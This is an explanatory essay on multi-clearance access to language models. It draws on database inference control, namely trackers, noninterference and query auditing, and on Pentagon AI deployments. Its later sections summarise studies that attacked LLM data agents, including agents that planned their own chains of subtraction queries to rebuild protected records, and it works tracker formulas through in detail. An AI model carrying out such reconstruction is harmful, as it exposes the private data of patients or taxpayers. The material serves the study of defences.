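# Can one language model safely answer users with different levels of access?

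## The problem and the standard of safety

Organisations that adopt a language model usually want it to answer questions about their own data, but few let all their staff see all of that data. A user's level of access, or clearance, is the set of data that the user may see. All other data is protected for that user, even if a colleague may see it. A model that serves them both must therefore give one of them information that it withholds from the other. Database researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. They found that users can combine permitted answers to infer a forbidden one, and they proved which defences prevent this.

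In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder, models on classified systems could read secret documents but not learn from them. Training would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the model. The benefit, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, is that such a model could give more detailed answers about situations that resemble past ones the public never heard of. Engadget also reports a warning that the model could reveal secrets to staff who lack the clearance for them.

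It is unclear how far the plan has progressed. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon meant to test the models on unclassified data first. Deployment has visibly grown since then. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) covers agreements, announced in May, to put models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five others on networks that handle secret and top secret data. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said in September that the newest models would spread to the secret network, the top secret network and the special access programs, which restrict information further even among people with high clearances. In all these cases the models read classified text when they answer, but none of the reports describes training on it.

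### One hospital, three users

Suppose a hospital runs one assistant, built on one language model, and three people use it.

| User | May see | Protected from this user |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Names, contact details, appointment times | Diagnoses, test results, doctors' notes |
| Researcher | Statistics about groups of patients | Any fact about an identifiable patient |
| Doctor | Full records of the doctor's own patients | Records of other doctors' patients |

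Clearances in most organisations are partly ranked and partly divided by subject or role, so the doctor is not simply "above" the other two. A heart specialist should not read the psychiatric notes of a patient treated by somebody else, and the receptionist sees appointments across the whole hospital that the specialist never looks at.

Military rules have long restricted access by both level and category, and in 1973 David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the research organisation MITRE for the US Air Force, expressed those rules mathematically. In their model, every document has a label made up of a level L (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) and a set C of categories, such as projects or regions. Every user's clearance has the same two parts. A clearance (L₁, C₁) *dominates* a label (L₂, C₂) when L₁ is at least as high as L₂ and C₁ contains every category in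 C₂. The categories enforce need-to-know. Someone with top secret clearance for one project cannot open a secret file from another, because the second project is missing from that person's set.

Two rules follow, which people usually remember as "no read up, no write down":

- A user may read a document only if the user's clearance dominates the document's label.
- A user, or a program running for that user, that is reading one document may write to another only if the second document's label dominates the first's.

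The second rule is aimed mainly at the software a general runs, though it also seems to stop the general from writing an unclassified memo. A program with a hidden fault or purpose could use the general's permissions to open a top secret file and copy it into a file that anyone can read. The second rule blocks the copying however badly the program behaves, so nobody has to inspect the program to know that the copying will fail.

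Training a model on the whole hospital's records in effect gives it read access to all of them, so its label must dominate every label in the hospital. Every answer it gives the receptionist is then a write down. Taken strictly, the two rules let such a model serve only people who may see everything, which defeats the purpose of sharing it. Bell and LaPadula did, however, allow for "trusted subjects", programs exempt from the second rule because somebody has shown that they will not misuse the exemption. One way to frame the question of the shared model is to ask whether a language model can ever qualify as a trusted subject, and what would count as showing that it does.

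The Pentagon's deployments are moving toward separate copies of a model on separate networks. This keeps classification levels apart without requiring anyone to trust the model, because a copy on the unclassified network can't reveal secrets it was never given. Compartments within a level are harder to keep apart. Two analysts can use the same top secret network while working on programs that neither may discuss with the other. A copy of the model that learned from both programs would again have to be trusted not to reveal to one analyst what only the other may know.

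### Reading a record and working it out

This scheme doesn't suit the researcher well. A count of diabetic patients is derived from clinical records, so under Bell and LaPadula's rules it inherits the clinical label, and the researcher isn't allowed to see it. But the hospital wants to release the count, and the danger is then of a different kind.

Access control consists of the rules that decide which stored items a user may read directly. Suppose a researcher may ask a hospital for counts but may not read individual records. The researcher asks how many women aged 91 from a certain village were admitted in March, and then how many of those have hepatitis C. Both answers are one. The researcher has followed the access rules, yet anyone who knows the village now knows the woman's diagnosis. Inference control is the set of methods that stop a user from working out protected data from answers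 the user is allowed to have. Refusing counts below, say, five gives little protection, because a user can often combine several large, permitted counts to recover the small one. Database researchers call such a set of queries a tracker.

Military secrecy has the same difficulty with prose. DefenseScoop (2024) asked Lugo, an official in the Pentagon's AI office, whether language models might assemble unclassified data into something classified. Lugo would not officially call it a problem yet and said people could already do this before generative AI, but worried about how fast the models work and how much material they can access. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) mentions an "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary pieces together a secret from items that the department declassified one at a time.

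A language model makes inference attacks easier because the user can ask for the conclusion, whereas someone attacking a statistical database has to think of the right queries and do the arithmetic. If the receptionist asks the hospital's assistant what a run of Tuesday appointments in a particular building probably means, the assistant may well be able to answer using only the appointment book and general medical knowledge.

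### Where the protected data sits

What an organisation can do about this depends on where the data is when the user asks the question. The data can be in the model's weights, in its context, or in a database or other tool that the model can query.

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they hold the information it can use without looking anything up. If the hospital trains a model on its records, some of the information in them ends up in the weights, spread across numbers that every user's questions pass through. The weights have no separate row for each patient that an administrator could lock, and deleting a patient's file afterwards leaves them unchanged. Unlike the deployments around it, the Pentagon's plan would put secrets in the weights, which would make a model harder to replace. After a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon decided to drop the models of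 the AI company Anthropic. By September 2026 about 90% of the work on its classified systems had moved to other vendors, according to an official interviewed for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). If a model only reads documents, its owner can replace it and leave the documents where they are. Had the secrets been in the weights, the Pentagon would have had to train the replacement on them again, and then guard or destroy the old copy.

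The context is the text a model reads when it answers: its instructions, the conversation so far, and any retrieved documents or stored memories. Its great advantage is that it can differ from one user to the next. Fortune (2026) describes a small group of companies that let organisations use commercial models on secret material in this way. They rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and places them in the context before the model writes its answer. US intelligence agencies had a similar system in 2024, which Microsoft built without an internet connection and designed to read files without learning from them. Even so, the computer scientist Jim Purtilo, speaking to ClearanceJobs (2024), warned of the danger of "spilling important tells to its other users". Keeping data out of the weights does not remove that danger. If the software retrieves a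 document for a user who lacks the clearance, or carries a memory from one user's conversation into another's, the protected text is in the context and the model can draw on it anywhere in its reply.

Data in a database or behind a tool stays outside the model until the model sends a query. A conventional system with conventional permissions then controls what comes back, so the result depends on whose permissions the query uses. If the hospital's assistant queries the records with the receptionist's permissions, the database will return only appointment times. If it logs in with a single account that can see everything, which is simpler to set up, the database can also return the diagnosis, and only the model can withhold it from the receptionist.

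Data also moves between these places. A query result enters the context, and the context can enter the weights if somebody later trains on stored conversations. Fortune mentions possible use in future training as a reason for caution about giving sensitive documents to a commercial model at all. A hospital that is careful about its training data may still end up with diagnoses in the weights if it neglects its chat logs.

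### Two hospitals that differ in one diagnosis

A model can leak a protected fact without stating it, so the definition of "leak" used so far, roughly "the model states a protected fact", is too narrow. Suppose a receptionist asks the assistant whether a patient, Mrs Lindqvist, can drive herself home after her appointment. Mrs Lindqvist has epilepsy, and the assistant suggests booking her a taxi. The answer names no illness, so a filter that searches for diagnoses would let it through. But if the assistant would have said she could drive had her diagnosis been migraine, the receptionist has learned something about the diagnosis.

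In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a property that covers this case, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. For any sequence of commands from all users, deleting the first group's commands and running the rest from the same starting point must leave the outputs the second group sees exactly the same.

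A diagnosis is in the hospital's records because a doctor typed it there, so the test translates easily from commands to data. Imagine two hospitals, D and D′. They are identical in everything the receptionist may see, including the appointment book, and they differ in one diagnosis: epilepsy in D, migraine in D′. The receptionist asks any series of questions, choosing each one after reading the previous answer. Noninterference requires that the receptionist's view be the same in both hospitals. Since a language model chooses its words partly at random, "the same" has to apply to probabilities. For every possible view v,

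Pr[view = v in D] = Pr[view = v in D′],

and this must hold for every such pair of hospitals and every way of asking. The view includes everything the receptionist can observe: the wording, a refusal, an error message, a reply that takes half a second longer. A receptionist who cannot tell which of the two hospitals is on the other end has learned nothing about the diagnosis from the assistant, however clever the questions were.

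The definition is demanding but narrower than it may look. It compares hospitals with identical appointment books, so it doesn't cover what the appointment book itself reveals. If Mrs Lindqvist has a weekly slot at the epilepsy clinic, the receptionist can infer from the book alone that she has epilepsy. Noninterference ensures only that the assistant will not use the hidden record to confirm this. The hospital decides whether clinic names should be visible at the front desk. An assistant can also satisfy the definition without being useful, for example by answering every question with the same apology.

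The requirement does not apply to Mrs Lindqvist's diagnosis when the user is the doctor treating her, since the doctor is supposed to see the difference. It cannot hold for the researcher, who needs accurate counts. If D has 212 epilepsy patients, D′ has 211, so an accurate count must differ between them. Strict noninterference would therefore forbid every statistic that depends on the diagnosis. The researcher needs a weaker standard that lets a single record change the answers a little and quantifies how much. Differential privacy is the best-known standard of this kind.

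### A guarantee and a failure rate

A proof of noninterference guarantees a limit on what any user can learn under stated assumptions. Testing a language model gives only a leak rate for the prompts tried. For example, a tester might try a set of prompts on a model instructed to withhold diagnoses from receptionists and find that it reveals a diagnosis 1% of the time.

If someone makes 1,000 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or about 99.996%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt, and the expected number of successes in all 1,000 is ten. To keep the chance of any leak in 1,000 attempts below 1%, the hospital would need a failure rate of roughly 1 in 100,000 per attempt. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run about 300,000 independent trials without a single failure.

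Real attempts are not independent, which can make repeated attacks either less or more effective. A model that has refused a question once may refuse the same wording every time, so repeating it gains nothing. But an attacker learns from each reply and keeps whatever partly worked, and the 1% covers only the prompts that the tester thought of. The number of users also matters, even when nobody is attacking. Harper reports that about half a million people use the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform nearly every day. If each of them asked one question a day that touched on protected data, a 1% failure rate would mean about 5,000 leaks a day.

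A fair objection to the stricter standard is that nobody holds people to it. A doctor who knows a diagnosis talks to the receptionist every morning without ever having proved that the diagnosis won't slip out, and hospitals accept that risk. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher whom Lawrence quotes, also doubts that most military information is sensitive enough for an occasional misclassification to matter much. This seems right for much office work, where a low measured failure rate may be enough. But the comparison with the doctor is weaker than it looks, because the receptionist can't ask the doctor a thousand reworded questions in an afternoon, as a user could with a model. The doctor would also soon notice the attempt, and could lose their licence for revealing the diagnosis.

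A guarantee holds only under its assumptions. A proof that ignores response times offers no protection against a user who measures them. A proof about one receptionist may not hold under collusion, in which several users pool the answers they receive. Every proof also assumes that the labels are correct. Lawrence describes an Air Force notice that reports high error rates and frequent over-classification in the existing human process, with a backlog of some 140 million pages of paper. The Pentagon now plans to test an AI-backed system for the labelling. If that system marks a secret as unclassified, a design that fully satisfies noninterference will still reveal it to any user who asks.

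## Trackers: how permitted statistics reveal one record

The obvious way to protect people in a statistical database is to refuse questions about small groups. A hospital with n patient records picks a threshold k and answers a query only if the group it covers contains at least k records. It also needs an upper limit. Someone who can get a total for all patients, and another for all patients except Mrs Lindqvist, only has to subtract. The full rule therefore answers a query about a group C only when

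k ≤ |C| ≤ n − k,

where |C| is the number of records in the group. Users describe groups by joining recorded attributes with "and", "or" and "not", for example "women over 60 who do not live in the city". The rule is cheap to run and needs no memory of earlier queries. By the end of the 1970s, though, researchers had shown that it barely slows down an attacker who knows a few ordinary facts about the target.

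### Splitting a description in two

Jan Schlörer of the University of Ulm found the basic attack, which uses an individual tracker. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) illustrates it with twelve employees of an imaginary university college. The threshold k is 2, so the database answers queries about groups of two to ten people. The attacker wants the salary of Dodd, the only female computer science professor. A query about female computer science professors covers only her record, so the database refuses it.

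So the attacker splits the description into "female" and "computer science professor". The five women earn $90,000 between them. The four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. Both queries are within the limits, and the difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. Asking for counts as well gives 5 − 4 = 1, which confirms that nobody else fits the description. In general, if the description C has the form "A and B", the tracker T is "A and not B", and

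sum(C) = sum(A) − sum(T).

Sometimes the pieces are themselves too small to query. The attacker then pads them with unrelated records so that each query covers a large group, and subtracts the padding afterwards. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, a 1989 survey by Adam and Wortmann, gives an example from a hospital database. The attacker knows that a certain patient is a 42-year-old man who works for a certain company. The attacker first counts all the women in the database, then everyone who is either a woman or a 42-year-old man from that company. If the second count is higher by exactly one, the description fits only him. A third query counts everyone who is either a woman or a 42-year-old man from that company who has schizophrenia. If this count is also one higher than the number of women, he has schizophrenia; if the two are equal, he does not.

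The attacker needs to know enough to single the person out. If the attacker had known only that Dodd was a woman in the computer science department, which has only two, a tracker could have produced figures for the pair without showing which belonged to Dodd. In medical data, though, a few characteristics can be enough. Schlörer took 100 random records from a medical database and found that ten or fewer characteristics identified 98 of them. A description with ten characteristics can be split in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so by Denning and colleagues' estimate an attacker could find an individual tracker within 1,024 queries.

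### One tracker for everybody

An individual tracker has to be built again for each victim. The main contribution of Denning and colleagues was the general tracker, a single group T that works against every record in the database. It can be any group whose size satisfies

2k ≤ |T| ≤ n − 2k.

Write not-T for everyone outside T. For any group C that is too small to query,

sum(C) = sum(C or T) + sum(C or not-T) − sum(T) − sum(not-T).

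Every record is in either T or not-T, so a record outside C appears once in the first two sums together and once in the last two, and cancels. A record inside C appears in both of the first two sums and once in the last two, so it is left over exactly once. The right-hand side therefore equals the sum over C.

The size limits on T ensure that the database will answer all four queries. C has fewer than k records and T has at most n − 2k, so "C or T" has fewer than n − k. Because T has at least 2k records, not-T also has at most n − 2k, so "C or not-T" has fewer than n − k as well.

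Take a hospital with 100 patients and k = 10, which answers queries about 10 to 90 of them. Forty patients came in through the emergency department, and they serve as T. The target is a man who did not, and whom the attacker can describe uniquely. The attacker wants to know how many units of alcohol he told his doctor he drinks in a week. Suppose the database returns these totals:

| Query | Patients in the group | Total units per week |
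|---|---|---|
| C or T | 41 | 352 |
| C or not-T | 60 | 455 |
| T | 40 | 310 |
| not-T | 60 | 455 |

The man drinks 352 + 455 − 310 − 455 = 42 units a week. None of the groups comes close to either limit. Because he is outside T, "C or not-T" is the same group as not-T, so those two rows cancel. An attacker who knows how he was admitted can skip them and use two queries. The four-query version works even if the attacker does not know whether the target is in T. The totals for T and not-T are the same for every target, so each further patient needs only two new queries.

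Raising k eventually rules out general trackers, because no group can satisfy the size condition once k exceeds n/4. The hospital would then have to refuse every query about 25 patients or fewer, and about 75 or more. But Denning and colleagues found another attack that works up to k = n/3. It uses two groups, T and a larger group U that contains it, with |T| between k and n − 2k and |U| between 2k and n − k. The total for "C or T" minus the total for T gives the total for the part of C outside T. The total for U, minus the total for U without the records that C and T share, gives the total for the part inside T.

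They tried this double tracker on the same twelve employees with k = 4, so the database answered only queries about four to eight people. Using the mathematics department as T and the professors as U, they found that Dodd had given $50 to a political campaign. They had no uniform method for thresholds above n/3, but individual trackers usually exist even when k is close to n/2, where the database answers almost no queries.

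### How easy trackers are to find

A general tracker always exists if n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 groups that a query can tell apart. For the hospital with k = 10, that means 21 groups, which a column of ages with 21 different values provides.

Finding a tracker takes little skill. Schlörer calculated that when all the values of each attribute are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible query groups are trackers. A group of patients chosen by tossing a coin for each of the 100 records, for example, would almost always have between 20 and 80 members, and any group of that size is a tracker. Real attributes are less evenly spread, and Denning and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases. They still expected attackers to find a tracker quickly by guessing, and a guess as simple as "all the women" will often work.

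A researcher can learn more from a database when the people in it are more varied, but such a database is also more certain to contain a tracker.

A user can also subtract totals taken before and after the data changes. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases*, a textbook excerpt, describes a user who compares a company's total payroll before and after new staff join. The increase is the newcomers' combined pay, even though both totals cover the whole company. A hospital that publishes daily totals has the same problem on any day when it admits only one patient.

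### Limiting the overlap between queries

Trackers work because the queries share most of their records. The groups "T" and "C or T" in the hospital differ by one patient out of 41. A designer might therefore forbid any query that shares more than r records with one of the user's earlier queries.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much this buys. In their model, every query returns the sum of exactly k records, no two queries may share more than r, and the attacker already knows l of the values. Revealing one further value then takes at least

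1 + (k − l − 1)/r

queries. The argument is about cancelling. To isolate one unknown record, the attacker must get rid of all the other unknown records, and a record can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query brings in k records. Leaving out the target and the l known values, at least k − l − 1 of them have to appear again, and each later query can repeat at most r.

With k = 10, r = 1 and no prior knowledge, the attacker needs at least ten queries. Dobkin and colleagues also gave a method that always succeeds in 2k − 1 = 19 queries, provided the database has at least 91 records. The attacker arranges 90 other patients in nine rows of ten and asks for the total of each row. The attacker then adds the target to each of the ten columns, making ten patients per column, and asks for those totals too. A row and a column share one patient, and two columns share only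 the target, so no query breaks the overlap rule. Subtracting the sum of the row totals from the sum of the column totals leaves ten times the target's value.

The lower bound is a formal guarantee. If the hospital enforces the overlap rule and stops each user after nine queries, a user with no prior knowledge cannot work out any single value exactly. The same settings also guarantee that the cancellation cannot work on a database with fewer than 55 records, however many queries the attacker asks.

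Nine queries, however, are very few for a researcher. If the hospital relaxes the overlap to five records, the minimum number of queries an attacker needs falls from ten to three. Under the strict rule, an attacker who already knows five of the values needs at least five queries, so a limit of nine no longer guarantees protection. Adam and Wortmann judged that for typical values of k and r the bound does not hinder an attacker in practice. They also pointed out that the rule fails against collusion. One user can ask for the total of ten patients, and a colleague can ask for the total of the same ten with one patient exchanged for another. If either of them knows the value for one of the exchanged patients, together they can work out the other's.

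The rule also blocks legitimate uses. A hospital could not release one total for all its patients and another for those on a particular treatment, because the second group is part of the first. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), concluded that overlap control "has no practical interest" because so many statistical studies depend on such comparisons.

The attacker doesn't always need to be able to choose the groups freely. In another example from Dobkin and colleagues, the database releases only twelve fixed totals of political donations: three by industry, three by party, three by region and three by how much the administration favoured the donor. Each total covers three of the nine donors. An attacker can use the twelve totals to work out what every donor gave, including the first donor's $60,000.

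Denning and colleagues concluded from their attacks that a database can't give exact statistics for any group a user names and also keep every record completely secret. Later designs gave up exact answers to every query, either by having an auditor refuse some queries based on earlier ones or by adding noise to the answers.

### When a language model writes the queries

Many organisations now let staff query their databases through a language model. A user asks a question in English, the model translates it into SQL, the standard database query language, and the user gets the result. The rule about what to protect is often written in English too, and the model has to decide whether a question breaks it.

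*SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to make this decision. The system receives the structure of the database, a security rule in ordinary language, the user's earlier questions with the SQL written for them, and the new question. It then either writes SQL or rejects the request. A typical rule forbids access to the names or identity numbers of students with learning disabilities. This rule sets no threshold k and doesn't specify how much a user may find out about a small class.

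The training data consisted of 28,883 examples that a language model generated from 2,000 synthetic databases. The harmful examples follow nine patterns, including direct requests, inference from aggregates, and "complement queries", which reveal information about a protected group by subtracting everyone else from the total. Similar-looking harmless examples were made by altering a crucial query in a harmful sequence so that the attack no longer worked. The model trained on these examples learned to write an analysis of the privacy risk before the SQL, and a further round of training taught it to prefer its correct attempts to its faulty ones.

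Liu and colleagues tested SafeNLIDB on two collections of cases. SecureSQL, an older benchmark from an overlapping team, has 932 cases, mostly with a single question. ShieldSQL, which they built for this study, has 540 cases and averages about two questions per case. The overall scores below are the percentage of all cases, harmful and harmless, that a model classified correctly. This version of SafeNLIDB started from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. GPT-4o is a 2024 model from OpenAI.

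| | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | SafeNLIDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldSQL, overall | 52.4% | 79.1% | 84.6% |
| Complement queries caught | 52.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Harmless cases allowed | 57.3% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| SecureSQL, overall | 54.9% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| Direct requests caught | 74.1% | 88.2% | 45.0% |
| Harmless cases allowed | 43.6% | 45.5% | 79.1% |

The training helped with subtraction attacks, at least of the kind in the training data, but the evidence is thin. Every score in the complement row is a multiple of four, which suggests only 25 test cases, and the same process produced ShieldSQL and the training examples. On SecureSQL, the more independent test, SafeNLIDB's overall score rose mainly because it stopped rejecting so many harmless questions. But it caught fewer than half of the direct requests for protected data, while the untrained model had caught about three quarters.

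The training sequences are also short, with one to three questions each, while a general tracker can take four queries and the row-and-column attack on an overlap limit takes 19. Liu and colleagues found that most of the methods they compared got worse as the number of questions grew. They reported that SafeNLIDB remained effective, but that result comes from ShieldSQL's short conversations.

### Agents that plan the attack themselves

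As well as translating, a data agent breaks a task into steps, runs several queries, examines the results and writes a report. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six such systems, four open-source and two commercial (Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent). They designed 14 attack techniques and wrote 25 attacks for each, 350 in total. They ran 3,075 tests, including repeats with other language models.

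Two of the techniques rebuild protected data from queries that the rules allow individually. In one, the user issues the queries one by one and combines the answers. In the other, the user gives the agent a single broad objective, and the agent works out the chain of queries and combines the results. Wang and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a tax database in which one region has a single taxpayer. Subtracting the total for all the other regions from the total for all regions gives that person's tax. The same subtraction led database designers to set an upper limit of n − k.

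They ran one open-source agent, DB-GPT, with four language models, which separates the effect of the model from that of the software around it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| System | User issues the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
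| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie | 0% | 4% |

Each cell covers 25 attacks, so a single success is 4% and small differences mean little. The difference between DeepSeek and the other models when the agent does the planning is large enough to take seriously. A possible explanation is that a stated objective reveals the attack's purpose, whereas separate queries look like ordinary analysis, but the experiment did not test this.

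These rates may not measure inference alone. The study counted an attack as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, even if it did not recover anyone's exact record. Both techniques also exploited a shared database account that can read more than the user is allowed to, so some of the successes may be failures of access control. Low rates can also have causes other than good protection. Wang and colleagues say that another open-source agent, DataInterpreter, had low exposure because it often failed to connect the task to the database at all.

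### What the model changes

The clearest change since 1979 is that an attacker may need less skill. Someone using a tracker then had to understand the idea, find a suitable group and write the formulas, while an employee with a data agent may only need to describe the result they want. Accidental disclosure is also more likely, because an agent looking for a thorough answer may subtract one total from another and expose a person without anyone intending it.

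Plain-language rules let a model consider what a statistic is about. A size limit treats a count of left-handed patients the same as a count of patients with HIV, while a model can recognize that the HIV count matters more. Denning and Schlorer suggested in 1983 that controls that interpret a query's wording might judge it better than controls that check only the size of the group. But a vague rule has no exact boundary, so nothing precise can be proved about it, and two reasonable readers could disagree about whether a given total breaks it.

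The model may also lack the facts needed to tell whether an answer is safe. SafeNLIDB bases its decision on the structure of the database and the earlier queries, without the records or the earlier results. But whether it is safe to release a total that leaves out one region depends on how many taxpayers live there. The same two questions are harmless if the region has 50,000 taxpayers but reveal a person's tax if it has only one, and the wording of the questions doesn't show how many there are.

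The algebra is the same as in 1979, whether a programmer or a language model writes the SQL. If the database returns exact totals for "C or T" and for T, and the target is outside T, the difference is the target's value. Instructing the model not to subtract does not prevent this, because the user can do it on paper. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking what an agent has disclosed over a whole session, which would catch more than checking each query separately. But a user can request the second total in a new session or ask a colleague to get it.

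## Query auditing, and how a refusal can reveal the answer

Trackers succeed against a database that checks each query separately. An auditor is a procedure that stores a user's past queries and answers and checks each new query against them. If the new answer, combined with the earlier ones, would let the user determine a protected value, the auditor denies the query. Otherwise it returns the true answer. Adam and Wortmann listed this exactness as an advantage of auditing, since the researcher gets correct statistics and is denied only those that would expose someone.

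### Three patients and their totals

Suppose three patients drink x₁, x₂ and x₃ units of alcohol a week, and a user has already received two totals:

x₁ + x₂ = 20

x₂ + x₃ = 26

These leave many possibilities open. If the first patient drinks t units, the second drinks 20 − t and the third 6 + t, and neither total settles what t is. Now the user asks for x₁ + x₃. Whatever number s comes back, the user can add it to the first total, subtract the second and halve the result:

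x₁ = (20 + s − 26)/2.

The other two values follow at once, so the auditor must deny the query.

To run this test on a computer, the auditor writes each query as a row with a one for every patient it covers and a zero for everyone else. The two answered queries are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The user can calculate any total that comes from adding and subtracting multiples of these rows, as in solving simultaneous equations. The user can therefore work out a patient's value if and only if some combination of the rows has a one in that patient's column and zeros everywhere else. Adding the new row (1, 0, 1) makes the combination (1, 0, 0) possible, which would reveal the first patient's value.

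Adam and Wortmann describe a program of this kind, the Audit Expert, which Chin and Ozsoyoglu published in 1982. It keeps the rows in a condensed form that captures what the user can derive. In the worst case, the number of steps needed to process a new query grows with the square of the number of records. For 10,000 patients that is on the order of 100 million steps, which was demanding for computers in the 1980s but is easy for them now.

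The Audit Expert checks only for exact disclosure, so it permits the total of 20, even though that total shows that neither of the first two patients drinks more than 20 units. If the total had been 0, the user would have learned both values, because nobody drinks a negative amount. The program would miss this disclosure because its algebra allows every x to be any number, including a negative one.

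### Why yes/no data is harder

Diagnoses are an extreme case of limited values, since a patient either has the disease (1) or does not (0). Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with four people. In hospital terms, the user learns three counts of patients with a disease:

x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

The linear test detects no disclosure because the equations wouldn't determine any of the four values if the values could be any real numbers. But the last two counts show that x and y are equal. They can't both be 1, or the first count would be at least 2. So both are 0, which makes w and z equal to 1, and the user has learned all four diagnoses.

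An auditor for yes/no data therefore has to find out whether any patient has the same diagnosis in every assignment of zeros and ones that fits the answers. With n patients, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, 2000) proved that this problem is coNP-complete. A method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of n would prove that P = NP, and so give efficient methods for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The problem stays hard even if each query must pick out a range on two attributes, such as age and income. For ranges on a single attribute, such as all patients between 40 and 60, the paper gives an exact and efficient method.

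Jonsson and Krokhin, in *Computational complexity of auditing finite attributes in statistical databases*, extended the analysis to attributes with any finite set of values, such as blood groups. They found that, for each class of statistical query, auditing either takes polynomial time or is coNP-complete. Auditing ordinary numbers can also be hard when users may mix different kinds of query. According to Xiong, in *Statistical Databases*, no polynomial-time method can audit sums and maximums together unless P = NP.

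These results concern the worst case, and a particular history of queries may be easy to check. An auditor can also avoid the hard problem by denying more queries than it needs to. Kleinberg and colleagues gave a quick test of this sort, which pairs each patient who has the disease with one who does not. If every query so far has covered both members of a pair or neither, swapping their diagnoses would leave all the counts unchanged, so no one can tell from the counts which of the two is ill. The auditor answers as long as every patient has such a partner.

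### When the denial gives the answer away

The pairing test is sound for checking a finished list of answers, but it can leak information if the hospital uses it to choose what to answer. Suppose a user's first query asks how many of two patients have the disease. If exactly one has it, they are partners and the auditor answers "1". If both or neither have it, the auditor denies the query. A user who knows how the auditor works learns from the denial that the two patients have the same diagnosis.

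Computer scientists separate offline auditing from online auditing for this reason. An offline auditor receives a complete set of queries with their true answers and checks whether a breach has already happened. An online auditor receives queries one at a time and must prevent a breach. In *Simulatable Auditing* (2005), Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim showed that it is unsafe for an online auditor to calculate the true answer, run the offline test with that answer included, and deny the query if the test fails, because the user also sees the denials, which depend on the true answer.

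Nissim's standard example needs only two queries. A user asks for the total of three patients' values and gets 15. The user then asks for the highest of the three, and the auditor denies the query. The highest value must be at least 5, since three smaller numbers could not add up to 15. If it were more than 5, several combinations would be possible, and the user could not work out any one patient's value. The answer would reveal individual values only if the highest were exactly 5, because then all three would have to be 5. The user can therefore infer from the denial that all three values are 5.

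Answering would have revealed the same thing, so with these three values the auditor had no safe reply once it had given out the total. It could have hidden them only by also refusing to give the maximum to users whose patients had other values, such as 2, 4 and 9.

A denial can also expose someone the denied query did not cover. In a second example from Shmatikov, every value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor denies any answer that would narrow a value to a range one unit wide. The user asks for d₁ + d₂, and the auditor denies it. The sum must therefore be at most 1 or at least 199, so both values are close to 0 or both are close to 100. The user then asks for d₂ + d₃. The auditor ignores its past denials, so it treats this query as safe and answers 50. That rules out a d₂ near 100, so d₁ and d₂ lie between 0 and 1, and d₃, which was not in the denied query, lies between 49 and 50.

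One proposed remedy is to deny some harmless queries at random, so that a denial no longer proves anything. Xiong points out that a denial still raises the probability that an answer would have revealed protected information. Xiong adds that the auditor must keep a record of the queries it denied at random, or the user will ask again, and must recognise the same query in a different form. Recognising rephrased queries is hard in a formal query language and much harder in English.

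Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, instead propose an auditor that works out everything a denial reveals and treats it as an answer when checking later queries. In the example with d₁, d₂ and d₃, it would record after the first denial that d₁ and d₂ are both at one end of the scale, and would then detect the danger in the second query. The method handles sums, maximums, minimums and deviations together, but it requires solving a series of optimisation problems.

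### Denials that the user could have predicted

Kenthapadi and colleagues instead removed the cause of the leak. A denial carries information if the auditor looked at something the user cannot see, namely the true answer to the new query. They called an auditor simulatable if its decision depends only on

- the queries so far, including the new one, and
- the answers already given.

The user has all of this too, so they could run the same procedure and know the decision before asking. A denial then reveals nothing about the data, because the auditor would make the same decision for every set of patient data that fits the answers so far, and learning the decision rules out none of these sets. In the language of noninterference, if two hospitals have given the same answers up to this point and one denies the next query, the other denies it too.

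The Audit Expert already has this property. It checks only which patients each query covers, not the totals, so in the three-patient example it would deny x₁ + x₃ whatever the patients drank. The size limit discussed earlier with tracker attacks has this property only if the user knows how many records a group contains. If the user describes a group in words and the database refuses because fewer than k patients match, the refusal reveals that the group is small.

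For other kinds of query, a general rule produces a simulatable auditor. The auditor checks every set of data that fits the past answers, and denies the query if the new answer would reveal somebody's value in even one of them.

### The price in extra denials

Under that rule, a user who has the total of three values can never get their maximum, because the auditor has to allow for all three being equal. A user who has the maximum can't get the total either. If the maximum is 9, the total might be 27, which would reveal all three values. The hospital can release either statistic but not both, even though releasing both would be harmless for almost every set of values.

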